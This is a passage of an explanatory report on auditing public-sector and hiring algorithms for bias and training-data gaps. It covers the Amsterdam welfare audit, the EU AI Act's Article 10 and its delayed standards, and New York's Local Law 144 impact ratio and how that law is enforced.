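Even when an agency knows who belongs to each group, privacy law may stop it from sharing individual records. Removing names is often not enough, because a person's age, postcode and benefit history together may identify them. In Amsterdam, outsiders designed the tests, and the agency ran them on its own data and shared only the totals.

Lighthouse Reports received confusion matrices from the city for eight traits: gender, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The matrices covered the original training and test data, the first test on past applications, and the live pilot, with results for the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could therefore trace the bias across these stages and apply definitions of fairness that the city had not chosen. They suggest that the arrangement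 could become a template for other public systems.

This approach also has drawbacks. The journalists spent eight months on their tests, and much of the work depended on the city's staff. Separate tables for gender and citizenship don't show how the model treated migrant women, so outsiders have to make another request for each new question. They must also trust the agency to run the tests correctly and report the real numbers. They can make cheating or mistakes easier to spot by asking for overlapping totals, since the counts for men and women must add up to the same number as the counts for citizens and non-citizens. A statistics office or another third party could also run the tests.

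Totals can still reveal something about individuals if the groups are small. Agencies can protect people further by adding a small random number to each count, a technique called differential privacy. In the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, random changes averaging about two people per count rarely led to a wrong conclusion when the sample had 1,000 people. With more than 5,000 people, changes of about 20 were tolerable.

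Other ways of protecting privacy worked badly. Some organisations offer auditors synthetic data, which are invented records with statistical patterns like those of the real ones. Zaccour and colleagues tested four programs that generate them. All four understated the disparities, and one made the groups look equal regardless of the actual disparity. This is a training-data gap in the audit itself, because such programs tend to underrepresent unusual people.

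Removing columns from the real records can have a similar effect. If the auditor must run the model on files without an important input, the measured disparity shrinks towards zero. Removing unimportant inputs did less damage, but the estimates became unreliable after two or three were removed from the insurance data and after five to seven were removed from the parole data. The agency can avoid this problem by running the model on the complete files before it removes the columns.

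When an agency buys an AI system, the vendor may control the data and the model, and the agency can run only the tests its contract allows. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing.

### What stays invisible

An auditor cannot recover an outcome that never happened, even with full access. Random checks can reveal future outcomes but not past ones, and they show only what the checker records. Algorithm Audit could not examine whether DUO's home visits were biased, and checking more students by the same method would not have settled that.

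Some groups are also missing from every register. For example, Statistics Netherlands counts students as having Dutch origin if their parents were born in the Netherlands, even if their grandparents came from abroad. If DUO's rules or staff treated these students worse than others, the extra flags and visits raised the figures for the Dutch group and made the measured disparity smaller. An automated search might find some of these students through their address or education, but nobody could confirm that they belonged to the group.

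Facts that no one collected are even harder to detect. If hearing attendance in the mountains depends on a bus that no file mentions, the auditor would see only that people with identical files behave differently, which could also happen by chance. To find the reason, someone would have to ask people why they missed their hearings.

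## What do laws ask audits to check, and what have those audits found?

The people who examined the welfare models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam mostly chose their own questions. When a law requires an audit, it largely determines what the auditor measures. The European Union's AI Act has rules on training data, but they do not apply yet. New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied to hiring tools since July 2023, only requires auditors to measure how often a tool favours people from each group.

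### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its main requirements on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, welfare and policing. Article 10 covers the data for these systems and applies to providers, the companies or agencies that develop them. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, providers must identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with this Regulation" and how to address them. This duty therefore covers a gap only if it prevents compliance with another requirement, most likely one of those in the table.

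| Gap | Closest requirement in Article 10 |
|---|---|
| Missing group | The data have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used |
| Missing outcomes | The provider examines how the data were collected and what they are assumed to measure |
| Missing place or period | The data take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use |
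| Missing variable | The data are as complete as possible for the system's purpose |
| Wrong proportions | The data are "sufficiently representative" |

Article 10 does not mention time. If a provider trained a model on rent disputes that predate a rent cap, a regulator who objected would have to argue that the data are no longer "relevant" or do not fit the "contextual" setting. The article does cover feedback loops, requiring providers to look for biases especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happened in Rotterdam.

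The Act sets no minimum number of records for data to be "sufficiently representative", but it judges the data by the system's purpose, which indicates the population they must represent. Rotterdam's model scored all welfare recipients, so the city could not have defended its training data by showing that they matched its past investigations. With only 52 records of people under 27, the data would very probably have failed the requirement.

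Article 10 itself does not require an outside audit either. Providers must document their compliance for the authorities, and some systems also need an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. Among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and welfare, these assessments currently concern only biometric systems such as face recognition, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A welfare office that builds its own fraud model would therefore mostly check its own compliance.

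### Permission to use sensitive data

The AI Act allows a limited exception to the privacy rules that make it hard to compare groups. The 2026 amendments moved this exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, not share it with any other party, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

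The condition about synthetic data may be easier to meet than it looks, since Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic data understated disparities between groups. The ban on access by other parties is a bigger obstacle for outside auditors. On its face, it would let them receive totals, as the journalists in Amsterdam did, but not the sensitive records.

The amendments extended the permission to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Lawmakers reasoned that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and can arise in tools outside the high-risk category. But Article 4a states that it does not oblige this wider group to look for bias, so an agency may be able to avoid checking without breaching the article.

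### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes the system's design. A training-data gap may therefore open in a system that is still exempt if the population changes.

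Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them. In October 2025 they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

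By July 2026 a standard on quality management had been published, but those on bias and on datasets were still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. The dataset standard is the most relevant to training-data gaps. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, describes a draft with metrics and a method for assessing whether data are representative and complete. Until that standard is finished, providers have no agreed European way to measure what Article 10 requires. The quality management standard doesn't provide one, because it concerns how a provider organises its work.

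### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. It applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The main measure, defined in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), is

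impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors calculate the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

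Suppose a logistics company trains a screening tool on the careers of its past supervisors, all of them men. Then 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 of each would do the job well. The tool has learned something about which men succeed but nothing about which women do, so its choices among the women are no better than random.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suited to the job | 400 | 400 |
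| Selected | 400 | 400 |
| Suited and selected | 320 | 160 |
| Suited but rejected | 80 | 240 |
| Share of suited applicants rejected | 20% | 60% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The tool gets a perfect impact ratio, although it rejects suitable women three times as often as suitable men. The ratio can also make an accurate tool look biased. If 50 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women were suited to the job, a tool that made no mistakes would have a ratio of 0.70.

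The audit would not reveal the lack of women in the training data either, because the city's rule does not require the auditor to examine those data. It requires data from the tool's use, which show whom the tool selected but not who would have done well. Error rates would be hard to measure even under a stricter law, because employers learn how people perform only if they hire them, a problem known as selective labels.

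For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That reveals little about an employer who interviews only the top 5 per cent. The auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, however many people are in it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, this could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable comparison. In the rule's own worked example, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women are 2.4 per cent of the 168 people, so the auditor can't omit their ratio. It is 0.67, but if one of them had scored differently, it would be 0.33 or 1.00.

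### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 116 audits, published in 44 reports, covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

The low number does not prove that employers broke the law. Employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools that outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier search that found 13 audit reports, takes its title from this problem.

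In 53 per cent of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Missing demographic data makes the other results hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants whose group is unknown could change the impact ratios. Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50 per cent of the group with the highest selection rate. The first group's impact ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. If another 30 applicants did not state their group and all of them belonged to the first one, its selection rate could be anywhere from 45/130 to 75/130, and its impact ratio from 0.69 to 1.15. By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios that the researchers could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that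 the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Some audits barely tested the tool. If an employer has too little data from the tool's use, the rule lets the auditor use other data, called test data, and 16 per cent of the reports did. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. With enough invented applicants, this gives every group a ratio near 1, regardless of how the tool scores real people. The rule also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's published audit was based on its own applicants.

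### The Comptroller's audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

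Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement.

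The department took the 32 companies it reviewed from publications that listed companies with published audits, so the review could not show how many employers had broken the law by publishing no audit.

The Comptroller has also audited the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city had been criticized for relying on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. In 2025, the Comptroller found that New York State lacked an effective framework for governing AI in its agencies.

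These criticisms concern whether a government knows which systems it uses. It must know that before it can ask about their training data. Agencies' own reports can also be wrong about facts an auditor needs. For example, Rotterdam's register entry was almost certainly wrong about age.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

Critics of Local Law 144 argue that its audits verify too little and that companies overstate what they show. Gerchick and colleagues cite a vendor that claimed its audit ensured that its screening was free of any bias, although the public version of the audit did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

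They recommend that future laws require audits to follow a standard format, check more groups and remain permanently available in a central public collection. These changes would make audits easier to find and compare, but they would not expose the logistics company's tool, because its impact ratio would still be 1.00.

Article 10 faces the opposite objection, that it addresses the right subject in terms too vague to enforce. Davenport (2025), who convenes the group drafting the data standards, asked in slides from June 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, how a standard could define the article's term "strictly necessary" and sought help with measures of bias. Efforts to speed up the work are also disputed. According to the law firm CMS, critics think a smaller drafting group weakens the consensus on which standards rest, while supporters think the measures balance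 urgency with transparency.

The experiments on group shares support the objection to some extent. A group's share mattered much more for some tasks than for others, so no single percentage could define a representative dataset. But a standard could instead require providers to report the number of training records and the error rate, with its margin of error, for each group and place in which they expect the system to be used. Providers would then have to justify any low count or high error rate.

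A regulator could check such a report and run some tests itself. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested police face recognition without examining the software's training data. That works for faces because the testers know who is in each picture. For bail, welfare checks and hiring, a provider could still report a very low error rate that covers only the people whom earlier decisions had let through.
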